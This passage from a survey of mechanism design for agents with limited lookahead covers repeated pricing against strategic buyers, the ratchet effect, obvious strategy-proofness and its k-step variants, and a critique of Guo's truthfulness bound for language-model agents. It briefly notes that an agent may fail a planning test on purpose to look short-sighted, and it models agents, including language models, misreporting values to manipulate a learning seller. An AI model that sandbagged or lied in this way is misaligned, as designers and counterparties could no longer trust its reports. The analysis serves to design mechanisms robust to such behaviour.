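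Agents can also differ in how deeply they reason about one another's beliefs. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The seller's best price depends on the buyer's, which depends on what the buyer believes about the seller's cost, and so on. A level-$k$ agent stops after $k$ rounds of this reasoning. This $k$ is unrelated to how many moves the agent plans ahead. Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, avoid most of this reasoning by letting the seller name a price below a fixed cap and the buyer accept or refuse it, so the seller needs only a belief about the buyer's value.

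An agent that discounts future payoffs may still plan to the end of the game. It multiplies a payoff $t$ rounds away by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later payoffs get less weight, but never zero. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, interpret $\gamma$ in two ways. The agent may not be around for later rounds, or it may prefer to get payoffs sooner.

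Limited computing power can stop an agent from finding its best move even when the game has only one best move. Börgers and Li list computational complexity as a separate dimension of simplicity. Zhang (2026) argues in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* that searching through one's own strategies can be hard even when there is only one contingency to consider. Zhang proposes letting agents compare neighbouring strategies and move to a better one until they reach a dominant strategy. A bidder in a second-price auction could do this by raising its bid a dollar at a time as long as the next bid is still below its value.

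A small game shows how all of these limits differ. Agent A holds a slot on a server, which it can sell or keep. If A keeps the slot, agent B chooses whether to deliver some data. If B delivers the data, A picks one of 1,000 schedules for the job, only one of which works.

- A sells the slot: A gets 6 and B gets 0.
- A keeps the slot, and B moves.
  - B withholds the data: A gets 1 and B gets 1.
  - B delivers the data, and A moves again.
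    - A picks the working schedule: A gets 10 and B gets 2.
    - A picks any other schedule: both get 0.

An agent with none of the limits keeps the slot, because it expects to find the working schedule and knows that B expects this too and will deliver. Every agent in the table has just one of the limits and sells the slot.

| The agent's only limit | Its estimate of keeping the slot | A change that would make it keep the slot |
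|---|---|---|
| It plans only its current move and fears the worst afterwards | 0 | Let it commit to a schedule when it decides to keep the slot |
| It cannot reason case by case about B | Anything from 1 to 10 | Guarantee it at least 6 if B withholds the data |
| It assumes that B acts at random | 5.5 | Tell it what B expects and why B will deliver |
| It halves the value of later payoffs | 5 | Pay for the finished job at once |
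| It can test only 10 schedules | 0.1 | Give it the working schedule |

The agent that plans only its current move would find the right schedule immediately if it reached that choice, but it does not consider the choice in time, so letting it commit early helps. The agent that can test only 10 schedules considers the choice from the start but cannot solve it, so giving it the schedule helps. Neither remedy helps the other agent. Raising the prize from 10 to 1,000 would persuade the agent that discounts, but not the one that plans a single move, which would still expect 0. The guarantee of 6 also works for the agent that thinks B acts at random. Whatever B does, the guarantee makes keeping the slot at least as good as selling it, so the agent's beliefs about B no longer matter.

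### A minimum or a maximum of foresight

Li's bidder plays the rising-price auction truthfully with one step of lookahead, and would play the same way with fifty. Extra lookahead is also harmless under *k-step obvious strategy-proofness*, Ferraioli and Ventre's test for agents that plan $k$ further moves. They prove that a mechanism that passes for one $k$ passes for every larger $k$. The smallest $k$ for which a mechanism passes then measures how simple it is, because a plan that an agent can justify with fewer steps is intuitively simpler, as *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (2024) explains.

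Other mechanisms are truthful only for agents that look at most $k$ moves ahead. Agents that look further have a reason to misreport, usually because the designer later uses their reports against them. For example, a seller that raises its price after every sale relies on buyers not anticipating the increase.

A designer can check the minimum number of moves an agent can look ahead far more easily than the maximum. An agent that solves a puzzle requiring $k$ moves of planning proves that it can look at least $k$ moves ahead. If it then fails a harder puzzle, that is only weak evidence of a limit, because it may be failing on purpose to seem short-sighted.

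### A lie that pays off in the next round

Suppose a seller offers a buyer's agent the same item in each of two rounds. The item is worth 10 to the agent each time, and the first price is 6. If the agent accepts, the seller concludes that its value is high and charges 9 in the second round. If the agent refuses, the seller charges 3. Refusing is a lie, because it implies a value below 6. With discount factor $\gamma$, the agent's two options are worth

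$$\text{accept: } (10-6) + \gamma(10-9) = 4 + \gamma, \qquad \text{refuse: } 0 + \gamma(10-3) = 7\gamma.$$

Lying pays when $7\gamma > 4 + \gamma$, which means when $\gamma > 2/3$. More generally, let $v$ be the agent's value, $p_1$ the first price, and $p_H$ and $p_L$ the high and low second-round prices. For an agent that would buy at either second-round price, lying starts to pay at

$$\gamma^* = \frac{v - p_1}{p_H - p_L}.$$

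The numerator is the profit an agent loses today by lying, and the denominator is the profit it gains tomorrow. An agent with a value of 12 has a threshold of 1, so it stays honest if it discounts the future at all. An agent with a value of 7 would not buy at 9, so it compares a profit of 1 now with $4\gamma$ later and starts to lie at $\gamma = 1/4$.

Bounded lookahead also protects the seller, because an agent that considers only the current round accepts at 6 even if it doesn't discount future rounds. If the agent also considers the next round, it is honest only when $\gamma$ is low.

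The seller earns 15 from an honest agent with a value of 10 and 3 from one that lies. If the seller ignored the first answer and charged 6 twice, it would earn 12 from either agent. Using the answer is therefore worthwhile only if the seller is at least 75% sure that the agent is honest.

More rounds make lying more attractive, because one refusal can lower many later prices. The threshold falls from 0.67 to about 0.46 if the second-round price also applies in a third round, and to 0.4 if it applies forever.

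### Learning prices from a strategic buyer

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem over $T$ rounds. The motivating case is online advertising, where many auctions have a single bidder, so the price depends only on the minimum the seller sets. The buyer's value in each round is drawn from a fixed distribution between 0 and 1 that only the buyer knows. The seller announces its pricing algorithm, and the buyer then chooses the strategy that maximises its discounted profit.

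Standard learning algorithms fail here. They guarantee the seller nearly as much as the best fixed price would have earned from the answers the buyer gave. If the buyer refuses every price above 0.01, the best price on that record is 0.01, and a good algorithm finds it quickly. Amin and colleagues therefore measure *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price $p^*$ would have earned from an honest buyer:

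$$\text{Regret} = T\,p^*\Pr(v \ge p^*) - \mathbb{E}[\text{revenue}].$$

The results depend on the buyer's *effective horizon* $T_\gamma = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$, which is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ in a long game. This is about 10 rounds for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

If the buyer's value is a fixed number $v$, the seller can start at a price of 1 and multiply it by a factor $\beta$ slightly below 1 after each refusal. A refusal then buys only a small discount. Amin and colleagues show that the buyer accepts at the latest when the price has fallen below

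$$\frac{v}{1 + (1-\beta)T_\gamma},$$

and that it keeps accepting from then on. For 10,000 rounds, their choice of $\beta$ is about 0.99. A buyer with an effective horizon of 10 then holds out until the price is at most about 9% below its value, and a buyer with an effective horizon of 100 may wait until the price is half its value. The seller's regret grows no faster than $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$.

If the value changes from round to round, the seller can work in phases that double in length. In each phase, it tries every price on a finite list and then charges the most profitable one for the remaining rounds. The buyer has no reason to lie in those remaining rounds, because its answers don't affect later prices. It can gain by lying during the trials, but the longer the trials are, the more it must give up to lie convincingly. The proof requires the value distribution to be smooth, so that two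 nearly equal prices cannot bring in very different revenues.

*Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) shows how random trial prices limit lying. If the seller draws each price uniformly between 0 and 1, a lie costs the buyer the difference between the price and the buyer's value. In 1,000 trial rounds, that difference is below 0.01 only about 20 times, so a buyer that lies more often than that loses at least 0.01 on each additional lie.

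Amin and colleagues also prove a limit on all such methods. For every pricing algorithm there is some buyer against which the regret is at least

$$\frac{T_\gamma}{12}.$$

Without discounting, $T_\gamma = T$, and the seller loses at least a twelfth of the maximum price per round on average, however long it has to learn. The proof reduces the repeated sale to a single one. A buyer reports a value, the seller simulates the whole sequence of rounds for a buyer with that value, and one round, drawn at random with weights $\gamma^{t-1}/T_\gamma$, determines the price and whether a sale takes place. Reporting the true value is optimal in this single sale because the simulated buyer already plays its best strategy. But any truthful single sale that buyers enter willingly loses at least a tenth of the maximum price for some value, and this loss carries over to the repeated sale.

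The seller can still learn the values of a buyer that does not discount the future. If the seller sets prices at random and ignores the buyer's answers, the buyer has no reason to lie. But the seller cannot profit from what it learns by changing the prices it charges that buyer.

When the buyer discounts the future, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on regret has narrowed. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that a broad family of algorithms in which prices only fall has regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$. It also gives an algorithm that comes within a factor of order $\log T$ of the lower bound by deterring the buyer from refusing prices below its value.

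### Horizons in the theory of active systems

Soviet researchers met the same problem in planned production. If a factory beats its target this year, the planner sets a higher target next year, so a manager who looks ahead holds output back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. V. N. Burkov founded the theory of active systems at the Institute of Control Sciences in 1969, and Novikov surveys how that theory dealt with the problem. Burkov and Tsyganov called a planning procedure *progressive* if a farsighted factory does best by showing its full potential, even though the planner learns from what the factory shows.

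The theory later made foresight a quantity in the model. In period $\tau$, an agent evaluates its future by

$$W_\tau = \sum_{t=\tau}^{T} \delta_\tau(t)\, w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is its payoff in period $t$ and $\delta_\tau(t)$ is the weight it gives that payoff. Its *farsightedness* $\xi$ is the number of future periods that carry any weight. Its *decision horizon* $L$ is the number of periods, including the current one, for which it chooses actions, and $L \le 1 + \xi$. Ordinary discounting uses weights $\gamma^{t-\tau}$, which never reach zero, so $\xi$ extends to the end of the game. Bounded lookahead caps $L$. An agent can therefore care about the next five periods while planning only two.

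A mechanism can work for agents with very little or a lot of foresight but fail for those in between. Novikov describes an agent that looks only one period ahead, so it sees the gain from breaking a plan but not the punishment that follows. Suppose breaking the plan costs 1 now, brings in 3 next period and leads to a fine of 5 the period after. An agent that considers only the present expects −1 and obeys. One that looks one period ahead expects 2 and breaks the plan, while one that looks two periods ahead expects −3 and obeys. A designer who tested only the most short-sighted and most farsighted agents would miss this failure.

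One incentive scheme in Novikov's survey avoids this dependence on foresight. The principal, who sets the rules, repays the agent's costs in a period only if the agent has followed the plan in every period so far. An obedient agent therefore breaks even, while one that deviates bears its costs that period and receives nothing afterwards, so it cannot gain over any horizon. A small bonus for obedience would make the agent prefer to obey instead of being indifferent. But the principal has to know the agent's costs, which is the information a truthful mechanism is supposed to obtain. Novikov contrasts this theory, which deals with limited foresight when everyone knows the current facts, with dynamic mechanism design, which includes Tian's framework and deals with private information that changes over time.

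The principal's own foresight matters too. If the agent sees further than the principal, it can depart from an early plan in order to change the plans it receives later. This may benefit both of them, because the principal was planning badly. The principal may also have to decide how long to bind itself to its announced plans. Suppose payoffs depend on the last $J$ periods, the principal counts $\xi_0$ future periods, and it commits itself for $L_0$ periods. When rewards depend on the agent's history, commitment costs the principal nothing if

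$$J + (L_0 - 1) \le \xi_0.$$

If two past periods matter and the principal counts five future ones, it can safely bind itself for up to four.

Novikov also compares this work with the theory of simple mechanisms, in which a mechanism must meet a standard set by the horizon, under worst-case assumptions about everything beyond it. In active systems theory, the horizon is a characteristic of the participants and the principal plans around it, so a plan may need to change if the horizon changes.

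### Lies that are hard to find

A designer might accept that profitable lies exist and rely on agents being unable to find them. This is tempting when few rules are truthful, as in voting without payments, or when truthful rules serve the designer less well than the manipulable mechanisms that Balcan and colleagues describe.

The usual evidence for such a barrier is a proof that finding the best lie is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no fast algorithm can find the best lie in every case. But the proof doesn't show how many cases are hard, and an agent needs to solve only its own. The agent doesn't need the best lie either. Suppose it has 40 jobs and could gain by hiding some of them from the mechanism. There are about a trillion sets it could hide, but only 820 contain one or two jobs. If it can guess the other agents' reports, it can use the mechanism's published rule to test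 hiding each of these 820 sets, and then hide the first one that improves its outcome.

A mechanism can work in practice even if it relies on solving a problem that has been proved hard in general. One example is the US spectrum auction that closed in 2017. As Li describes it, the Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up broadcast rights through a falling-price auction. To check which stations could stay on the air together, the Commission had to solve a graph-colouring problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million possible conflicts. The general problem is NP-hard, but the auction's software solved the cases it needed.

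Most stations could not have checked that software, but they still had good reason to bid truthfully, because each one only had to compare the current price with the value of staying on the air. The hard computation was left to the organiser. A mechanism that relies on profitable lies being hard to find needs the bidders to face the hard computation instead.

Evidence about typical cases is more useful than a proof about the worst case. The algorithm that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs is no longer perfectly strategy-proof, because it was adjusted to accommodate couples. Li cites computational experiments in which an applicant had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain from a false ranking. Most applicants have no profitable lie to find, so this protection does not depend on their being bad at computation.

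### Longer horizons and slower feedback

The main objection to relying on short-sighted agents is that they can come to look further ahead. Ferraioli and Ventre suggest that a software agent may plan only a few moves because it lacks the data to model later ones and would need retraining to go further. That limit lasts only until the next training run. The seller in the two-round example might get honest answers for a year, then start losing money after the buyer updates its agent, even though the auction hasn't changed.

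A designer can respond by making foresight less valuable. Haghtalab and colleagues study a *Stackelberg game*, in which a principal moves first and an agent responds, as when a seller posts a price. The principal does not know the agent's payoffs and tries to learn them over many rounds. The agent knows the principal's learning algorithm and discounts by some $\gamma$ below 1. If the principal waits $D$ rounds before using any response, and payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, then everything the agent can still influence is worth at most

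$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent will not give up more than $\varepsilon$ now to influence it. To keep this amount below a chosen $\varepsilon$, a delay of $D = \lceil T_\gamma \log(T_\gamma/\varepsilon) \rceil$ rounds is enough, with $T_\gamma = 1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives these delays:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon (rounds) | Sufficient delay (rounds) |
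|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 922 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,513 |

The principal can also collect responses in batches and update only after each batch. Haghtalab and colleagues show how to turn any policy with batches of $B$ rounds into one with a delay of $B$ rounds, with at most twice the regret.

For a buyer with a fixed value, this becomes a slow binary search. The seller keeps an interval that must contain the value, posts the midpoint once, then charges a price near the bottom of the interval for many rounds before testing again. The buyer might lie if its value is close to the test price, so the seller leaves a margin when it narrows the interval, which shrinks by a quarter each time instead of a half. Regret grows only as fast as $\log T + T_\gamma \log T_\gamma$. The seller has to know $\gamma$ to choose the delay. In pricing and in security games,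 where a defender learns which targets an attacker prefers, the learner can handle an unknown $\gamma$ by running several copies of the algorithm with longer and longer delays, with some extra regret.

Delay works even better against an agent that ignores everything beyond a fixed horizon, measured in rounds. Any delay longer than the horizon removes the incentive completely, whether or not the agent also discounts the future. If an update doubles the horizon, the designer may have to double the delay.

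If an agent looks ahead without limit and does not discount, any finite delay is too short once the game is long enough. Interest rates alone provide very little discounting between rapid rounds. If a firm discounts by 5% a year, its effective horizon is about 20 years, whether its agent trades once a day or a thousand times a second, and the formula gives a delay even longer than that. The discounting therefore has to come from another source. Amin and colleagues give the example of advertising, where the value of showing an advert to someone who has viewed a product falls quickly after the viewing, and an advert for a film is almost worthless long after its release. A buyer of cloud storage may have no similar reason to prefer buying now over buying later.

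A seller with many buyers can instead set each buyer's price using only what other buyers have done. No buyer's answer then affects its own later prices, so honesty is optimal however patient the buyer is and however far ahead it plans, as long as the buyers do not coordinate their answers.

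## Mechanisms that stay truthful for agents who plan few moves ahead

A designer who does not know how far ahead agents plan can choose a mechanism that requires very little planning. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several tests for such mechanisms. The tests differ in what an agent must be able to work out for itself.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li proposed *obvious strategy-proofness* in 2017 for agents that cannot reason case by case about what others might do. Take any point at which the truthful strategy and some other strategy first call for different moves. The truthful strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at every such point,

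$$\min_{\text{others' play}} u_i(\text{truthful strategy}) \;\ge\; \max_{\text{others' play}} u_i(\text{other strategy}).$$

A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, for every agent and every type, the worst outcome the agent could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best it could get by deviating, judged from the point where it would first deviate. Ordinary dominance only requires honesty to do at least as well as deviation against the same play by the others.

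The falling-price sale of two tasks, in which agents A, B, C and D have costs of 2, 3, 5 and 9, passes this test. Leaving gives A a payoff of 0 at any price. Staying truthfully cannot give A less than 0 while the price is above 2, and staying cannot give it more than 0 once the price has fallen to 2. The same reasoning applies to B, C and D, with their own costs in place of 2.

The sealed VCG version of the sale fails because the worst result of honesty is below the best result of lying. If A reports its true cost of 2 and two of the others report 1, A gets no task and gains 0. If A reports 4 and the others all report 10, A gets a task for a fee of 10 and gains 8. Reporting 2 does at least as well as reporting 4 against any one set of rival reports, but an agent has to hold the rival reports fixed to see this.

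Li also proved that a mechanism is obviously strategy-proof exactly when an agent can recognise its dominant strategy from a partial description of the mechanism. This description lists the questions the agent might face, the answers it may give and the outcomes that could follow, but not how the outcome depends on the other agents' unseen moves. A could therefore play the clock correctly without knowing how many rivals it has or what software the client runs.

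Few kinds of mechanism pass. If an auction must give an item to the bidder who values it most, and only the winner may pay, the rising-price auction is the only format that passes. Under weaker requirements, a larger class passes, which Li calls *personal-clock auctions*. In these auctions, roughly, each participant repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed outcome, such as leaving with nothing, and a tentative deal whose price gets steadily worse.

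The ordinary revelation principle does not help here, because it would replace the clock auction with its sealed-bid version, which lacks the property. Andrew Mackenzie proved a substitute in which agents take turns publicly narrowing down their types. Making the moves public does no harm, since hiding them can only worsen the worst outcome from honesty and improve the best outcome from lying.

### Planning zero, one or unlimited steps

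Obvious strategy-proofness removes the need to reason about others but puts no limit on how far an agent must plan its own moves. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan added such a limit in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (2023). At each turn, an agent chooses its current move and a plan for its next $k$ moves. The plan is *k-step simply dominant* if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of making any other move now. The agent may replace this plan at its next turn. With no limit on $k$, this condition becomes obvious strategy-proofness.

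If an agent plans zero moves ahead, its current move has to be best whatever it does later. Pycia and Troyan call this *strong* obvious strategy-proofness. A take-it-or-leave-it price meets this condition because the agent has no later moves. Suppose the client offers 6 per task to D, C, A and B in that order. D refuses, C and A accept, and the sale ends. The work costs 7 instead of 5 because C took a task that B could have done for 3, and the client pays 12 instead of 10. A lower price might have avoided this, but the client would have had to guess that price.

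The clock passes the test when agents can plan one step ahead. At each price above 2, A can safely plan to stay now and leave at the next price, as Li's bidder did in the rising-price auction.

### What if the agent cannot rely on replanning?

Ferraioli and Ventre test a different plan. In their *k-step obvious strategy-proofness*, the agent follows the truthful strategy now and for its next $k$ moves, then may make any moves, including the worst available. The truthful strategy must still be at least as good as any deviation.

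In one example, bidders can have values of \$1, \$2, \$3, \$4 or \$5, and the price rises by \$1 at a time. A bidder with a value of \$4 is deciding whether to bid at \$2. Quitting would give it a payoff of 0.

| Test | Plan made at \$2 | Worst result | Is bidding justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step simple dominance | Bid at \$2, quit at \$3 | 0 | Yes |
| One-step obvious strategy-proofness | Bid at \$2 and \$3 | −1 | No |
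| Obvious strategy-proofness | Bid at \$2, \$3 and \$4, quit at \$5 | 0 | Yes |

The first plan is safe because it ends with the bidder quitting, although the bidder will not actually quit at \$3. The second plan matches what a truthful bidder would do, but it ends with the bidder still in the auction. The bidder might then win at \$5 and lose \$1.

A two-step plan covers the prices up to \$4 and leaves the decision at \$5 open, but it can still pass because the designer can adjust the payments. If a bidder that accepts the final price pays \$4 instead of \$5, a bidder with a value of \$4 neither gains nor loses by accepting by mistake, and a bidder with a value of \$5 still wants to accept.

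Ferraioli and Ventre describe Pycia and Troyan's agents as optimistic about the moves they have not planned, and their own agents as pessimistic. In the clock auction, replanning matters more than optimism, because a plan that ends in quitting leaves no unplanned moves to be optimistic about. The two tests are also the same at zero steps, where both allow for the agent's worst later moves.

Which test to use depends on why an agent's plans are short. An agent that will reconsider at every price, using the same value each time, can safely use plans it never completes. If someone might replace the agent or rewrite its instructions partway through the auction, the stricter test gives protection that the other does not.

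### Whether one step is stricter than obvious strategy-proofness

Papers seem to disagree about whether Pycia and Troyan's one-step simplicity is stricter than obvious strategy-proofness. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* presents it as a stricter standard that few mechanisms meet unless they let one agent dictate the outcome. Ferraioli and Ventre report that the two are equivalent.

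Both claims can be true because they concern different settings. Ferraioli and Ventre credit Pycia and Troyan with proving the equivalence for *binary allocation problems*, in which each agent either wins or does not. In these problems, the mechanism can work like a clock auction, and an agent unsure about continuing can always plan to leave at its next turn.

Without payments, a mechanism may lack such an exit. Suppose an agent can take a server slot it values at 5. If it passes, it will be offered a slot worth 1, and if it passes again, it can have one worth 9. An agent that plans the whole game can pass twice and be sure of 9, so passing is obviously dominant. An agent that plans only one further move can either pass and then take the slot worth 1, or pass twice and leave its last decision open, in which case it might end up with nothing. Neither plan guarantees 5, so one-step simplicity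 is stricter than obvious dominance in this game.

Ferraioli and Ventre's claim that the two tests agree for every problem depends on their optimistic reading, in which an agent assumes its unplanned moves will go well. In the example, such an agent does pass twice. If agents instead assume the worst about unplanned moves, we can rely on the equivalence only in settings where someone has proved it. A designer could also avoid the difficulty in the example by offering all three slots at once, so a simpler game may still reach the same outcome as a game that fails the one-step test.

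Pycia and Troyan call the general form of obviously strategy-proof mechanisms without payments *millipede games*. Agents move one at a time. On its turn, an agent can *clinch* one of the outcomes on offer, which settles its result, or it can pass. Passing is obviously best only if an agent that passes and then plays truthfully never ends up with less than the best outcome it could have clinched. The slot game meets this condition for an agent that wants the last slot most.

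### At most k+2 questions

Ferraioli and Ventre work out exactly what their $k$-step test allows for binary allocation with payments when each agent's type is a single number. The mechanism can question each agent at most $k+2$ times. Consecutive questions to the same agent count as one, because the mechanism could combine them. The last of the $k+2$ questions can affect the agent's own outcome only by separating its highest or lowest remaining type from the rest.

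The limit follows from the test's use of the worst case. At its first turn, an agent plans its first $k+1$ answers, and honesty has to be safe even if every later answer is wrong. The later answers can therefore have very little influence over what the agent gets, though they can still affect the other agents.

The result doesn't extend to problems with more than two outcomes per agent. Ferraioli and Ventre give an example in which an agent can do 0, 1, 2 or 3 units of work for total pay of 0, 4, 7 or 9, and its cost per unit is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The mechanism first asks whether the cost is 4 and, if so, assigns no work. Suppose the cost is 3 and the agent truthfully says that it is not 4. Whatever mistakes it makes later, its profit will be 0 or 1, and it would have got 0 by saying that its cost was 4. This mechanism asks up to three questions, yet it satisfies the condition with $k = 0$.

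### Greedy algorithms and the limit of eight types

The binary result can also be stated in terms of *greedy algorithms*, which settle one agent at a time and never reconsider. A forward greedy algorithm accepts the best remaining agent, and a reverse greedy one rejects the worst. The task clock is reverse greedy because it rejects D, then C, and keeps the rest. Ferraioli, Penna and Ventre showed in 2021 that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms for binary problems are essentially greedy algorithms, which may run forwards for some agents and in reverse for others. In the $k$-step version, there is also a limit of $k+2$ on the number of times each agent can come up for a decision, again counting consecutive decisions as one.

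If there are many possible types, a clock needs many questions. An ordinary rising-price clock for one item and $|D|$ possible values asks each bidder up to $|D| - 1$ questions, so it passes when $k \ge |D| - 3$. Asking the questions in a different order roughly halves the foresight that bidders need. Writing $d$ for half the number of types, Ferraioli and Ventre show that a reverse greedy algorithm can pass whenever

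$$k \ge d - 2.$$

With $k = 2$, this gives $d \le 4$, so the mechanism can handle at most eight types in the worst case. The plain clock can handle only five.

| Possible types | Steps needed by the plain clock | Steps needed by the best order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 17 | 8 |
| 100 | 97 | 48 |

(For an odd number of types, $d$ is half the number, rounded up.)

The better order keeps one bidder one price ahead of the others. The example below shows this order for two bidders with values from 1 to 8.

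| Turn | Question to bidder 1 | Question to bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is your value 1 or more than 1? | Is it 1, 2 or more than 2? |
| 2 | Is it 2, 3 or more than 3? | Is it 3, 4 or more than 4? |
| 3 | Is it 4, 5 or more than 5? | Is it 5, 6 or more than 6? |
| 4 | Is it 6 or more than 6? | Is it 7 or 8? |

A bidder that names an exact value drops out, except in the last turn. Once bidder 1 has said that its value is more than 1, the auctioneer can safely reject bidder 2 if bidder 2's value is 2, because bidder 1's value is at least as high. The auctioneer could not yet reject bidder 2 with a value of 3, since bidder 1's value might be only 2. In the last turn, bidder 2 answers first and wins if its value is 8. If bidder 2's value is 7, bidder 1 wins unless bidder 1's value is 6. Each bidder has answered at most four questions, which is $k+2$ for $k = 2$.

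A forward greedy algorithm cannot save questions in this way when there are many agents. To accept an agent, the mechanism must know that no rival is better, whereas it can safely reject an agent once it knows of one rival that is at least as good. Forward greedy algorithms therefore need $k \ge |D| - 3$ in the worst case, like the plain clock. Ferraioli and Ventre conclude that reverse greedy algorithms are better suited to agents with limited foresight.

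Below the threshold, for any factor $\rho$, there are type sets for which every mechanism that passes the $k$-step test can end up with only $1/\rho$ of the best possible value. In the proof, each type is more than $\rho$ times the one below it. If a sale has ten possible values and each is over 100 times the last, a mechanism for agents with $k = 2$ may realise less than 1% of the best value. If the ten values are instead the whole numbers from 91 to 100, giving the item to any agent realises at least 91%. The limit of eight is therefore a serious constraint only when rough distinctions between types are not good enough. Ferraioli and Ventre suggest that better results may be possible when types fall into a few clusters.

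### What simple mechanisms exclude

Some useful rules, such as *top trading cycles*, are strategy-proof but have no obviously strategy-proof form, however much foresight the agents have. In top trading cycles, each agent starts with an item and points to the owner of the item it likes best. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, the agents in it trade and leave, and the others point again.

With three or more agents, no sequence of questions makes this rule obviously strategy-proof. Suppose three agents each own a server slot and like their own slot least. Each has two possible types, depending on which of the other two slots it prefers. Some agent must reveal its type first. Call it agent 1, and suppose it prefers slot 2.

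- If it says so, agents 2 and 3 may want each other's slots. Agent 1 then keeps its own slot, which is its last choice.
- If it claims to prefer slot 3, agent 3 may want slot 1. Agent 1 then gets slot 3, its second choice.

The worst outcome from answering truthfully is worse than the best outcome from lying, so the test fails at the first informative answer. Adding agents that only want to keep their own slots does not change this. The problem disappears with two agents, because an agent that says it would rather have the other's slot will at worst keep its own.

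*Stable matching* has a similar problem. A matching of applicants to jobs is stable if no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Ferraioli and Ventre report that earlier work found no obviously strategy-proof mechanism for stable matching in general, though some exist under extra assumptions. For example, if every employer ranks the applicants in the same order, the applicants can take turns in that order, choosing from the remaining jobs, and each does best by choosing its favourite.

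Other problems have simple mechanisms that find only approximate solutions. Suppose a machine has three requests for time, worth 9, 10 and 9, and the middle one overlaps with both of the others. The best schedule takes the two outer requests for a total of 18. A reverse greedy algorithm rejects one of the 9s first, which rules out that schedule, and ends with the request worth 10. It is certain to get at least half of the best total in this example, because a schedule with no room for another request contains at least half as many requests as the largest one. Ferraioli and Ventre prove a guarantee of this kind for a broad family of selection problems, and $k \ge d-2$ is enough to achieve it.

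Greedy mechanisms generally give worse approximations when each agent has more than two possible outcomes. One example is dividing jobs among machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Earlier work by Ferraioli and Ventre found that the approximation hardly improves when agents can reason case by case about a few rivals, and improves greatly only when they can do so about very many. A mechanism that monitors agents while they work, and can sometimes detect and punish lies, can implement any rule in an obviously strategy-proof way, but this requires either very large fines or checks on many agents.

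### Easy steps can still add up to mistakes

A mechanism can pass these tests and still work no better in practice. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, 160 people in pairs divided 20 units of a good over 12 rounds. Each person had a preferred amount and lost money for every unit above or below it. Two teaching assistants sharing 20 hours of tutoring would face a similar problem. The target was the *uniform rule*, which gives both people 10 if both want at least 10 or both want at most 10. Otherwise, it gives one person their preferred amount and the other the rest, choosing whichever such division is closer to equal. For example, people who want 17 and 5 get 15 and 5.

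In the obviously strategy-proof version, each person starts with 10 units and asks for one more or one fewer. If they ask for opposite changes, their shares move one unit at a time until someone stops. A person only has to see that the next change brings them closer to their preferred amount and that they can stop after it.

This version did no better than asking both people for their preferred amounts at the same time, which produced the uniform outcome in about half the cases. Letting one person report after seeing the other's report helped a little. Showing both people the results of their tentative reports before the reports became final helped much more.

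Single decisions in the step-by-step version were more often truthful than in any other version, but a pair had to get several of them right. If people make the right choice 95% of the time, they make ten right choices in a row only about 60% of the time. Untruthful reports in the direct version also often led to the uniform outcome anyway. The versions are not fully comparable, because the step-by-step sessions took place in 2021 and all the others in 2017.

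### Guo's violation rate for language models

Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms for language models, after arguing that VCG fails for them. The argument against VCG rests on a reversed payment, so the recommendation has to stand on its own. Theorem 5.3 of the thesis supports it with a bound on the *violation rate* $\varepsilon$, the probability that an agent departs from the truthful strategy:

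$$\varepsilon \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad \varepsilon_2 \le T\,\frac{\sigma_\pi^2}{\delta_{\min}^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the agent's error rate within its planning horizon, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the probability that changing the prompt reverses its preference. The agent makes $T$ decisions, $\sigma_\pi$ measures how much prompts shift its valuations, and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest margin by which honesty beats deviation. The bound does not cover how much an agent gains when it deviates from the truth.

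The sum is valid even without Guo's assumption that the two kinds of failure are nearly independent, because the probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

The first term adds little because it is just the agent's error rate, which the theorem takes as given. It is also unclear whether this rate is per game or per action. Guo measures it as a share of whole games but later reads the total of 0.157 for GPT-4 as about one violation in six actions. If violations occur at that rate per action and are independent, an agent that acts ten times has about an 84% chance of departing from the truth at least once. The theorem multiplies the prompt term, but not the error term, by the number of decisions.

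The second term uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its average. This works if prompt effects average to zero. A system prompt that always makes the agent more eager to win shifts the average, so the inequality does not cover it.

With the thesis's design values, $T = 10$ and $\sigma_\pi/\delta_{\min} = 0.05$, the bound on prompt reversal is $10 \times 0.05^2 = 0.025$. Two of the four models Guo tested had measured rates above this bound, at 0.031 and 0.027. The excess is small and may be noise, but the results do not establish that the design values hold for those models.

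The bound also gets weaker quickly as a clock's price steps get smaller. Suppose the price moves over a range of 10, prompt changes shift valuations by 0.05, and the smallest margin equals one price step. With steps of 1, the bound is 0.025. With steps of 0.5, the agent makes twice as many decisions at half the margin, and the bound rises eightfold to 0.2. With steps of 0.25, it reaches 1.6, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. Larger price steps therefore help with prompt changes as well as with short planning horizons.

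### Guo's task market

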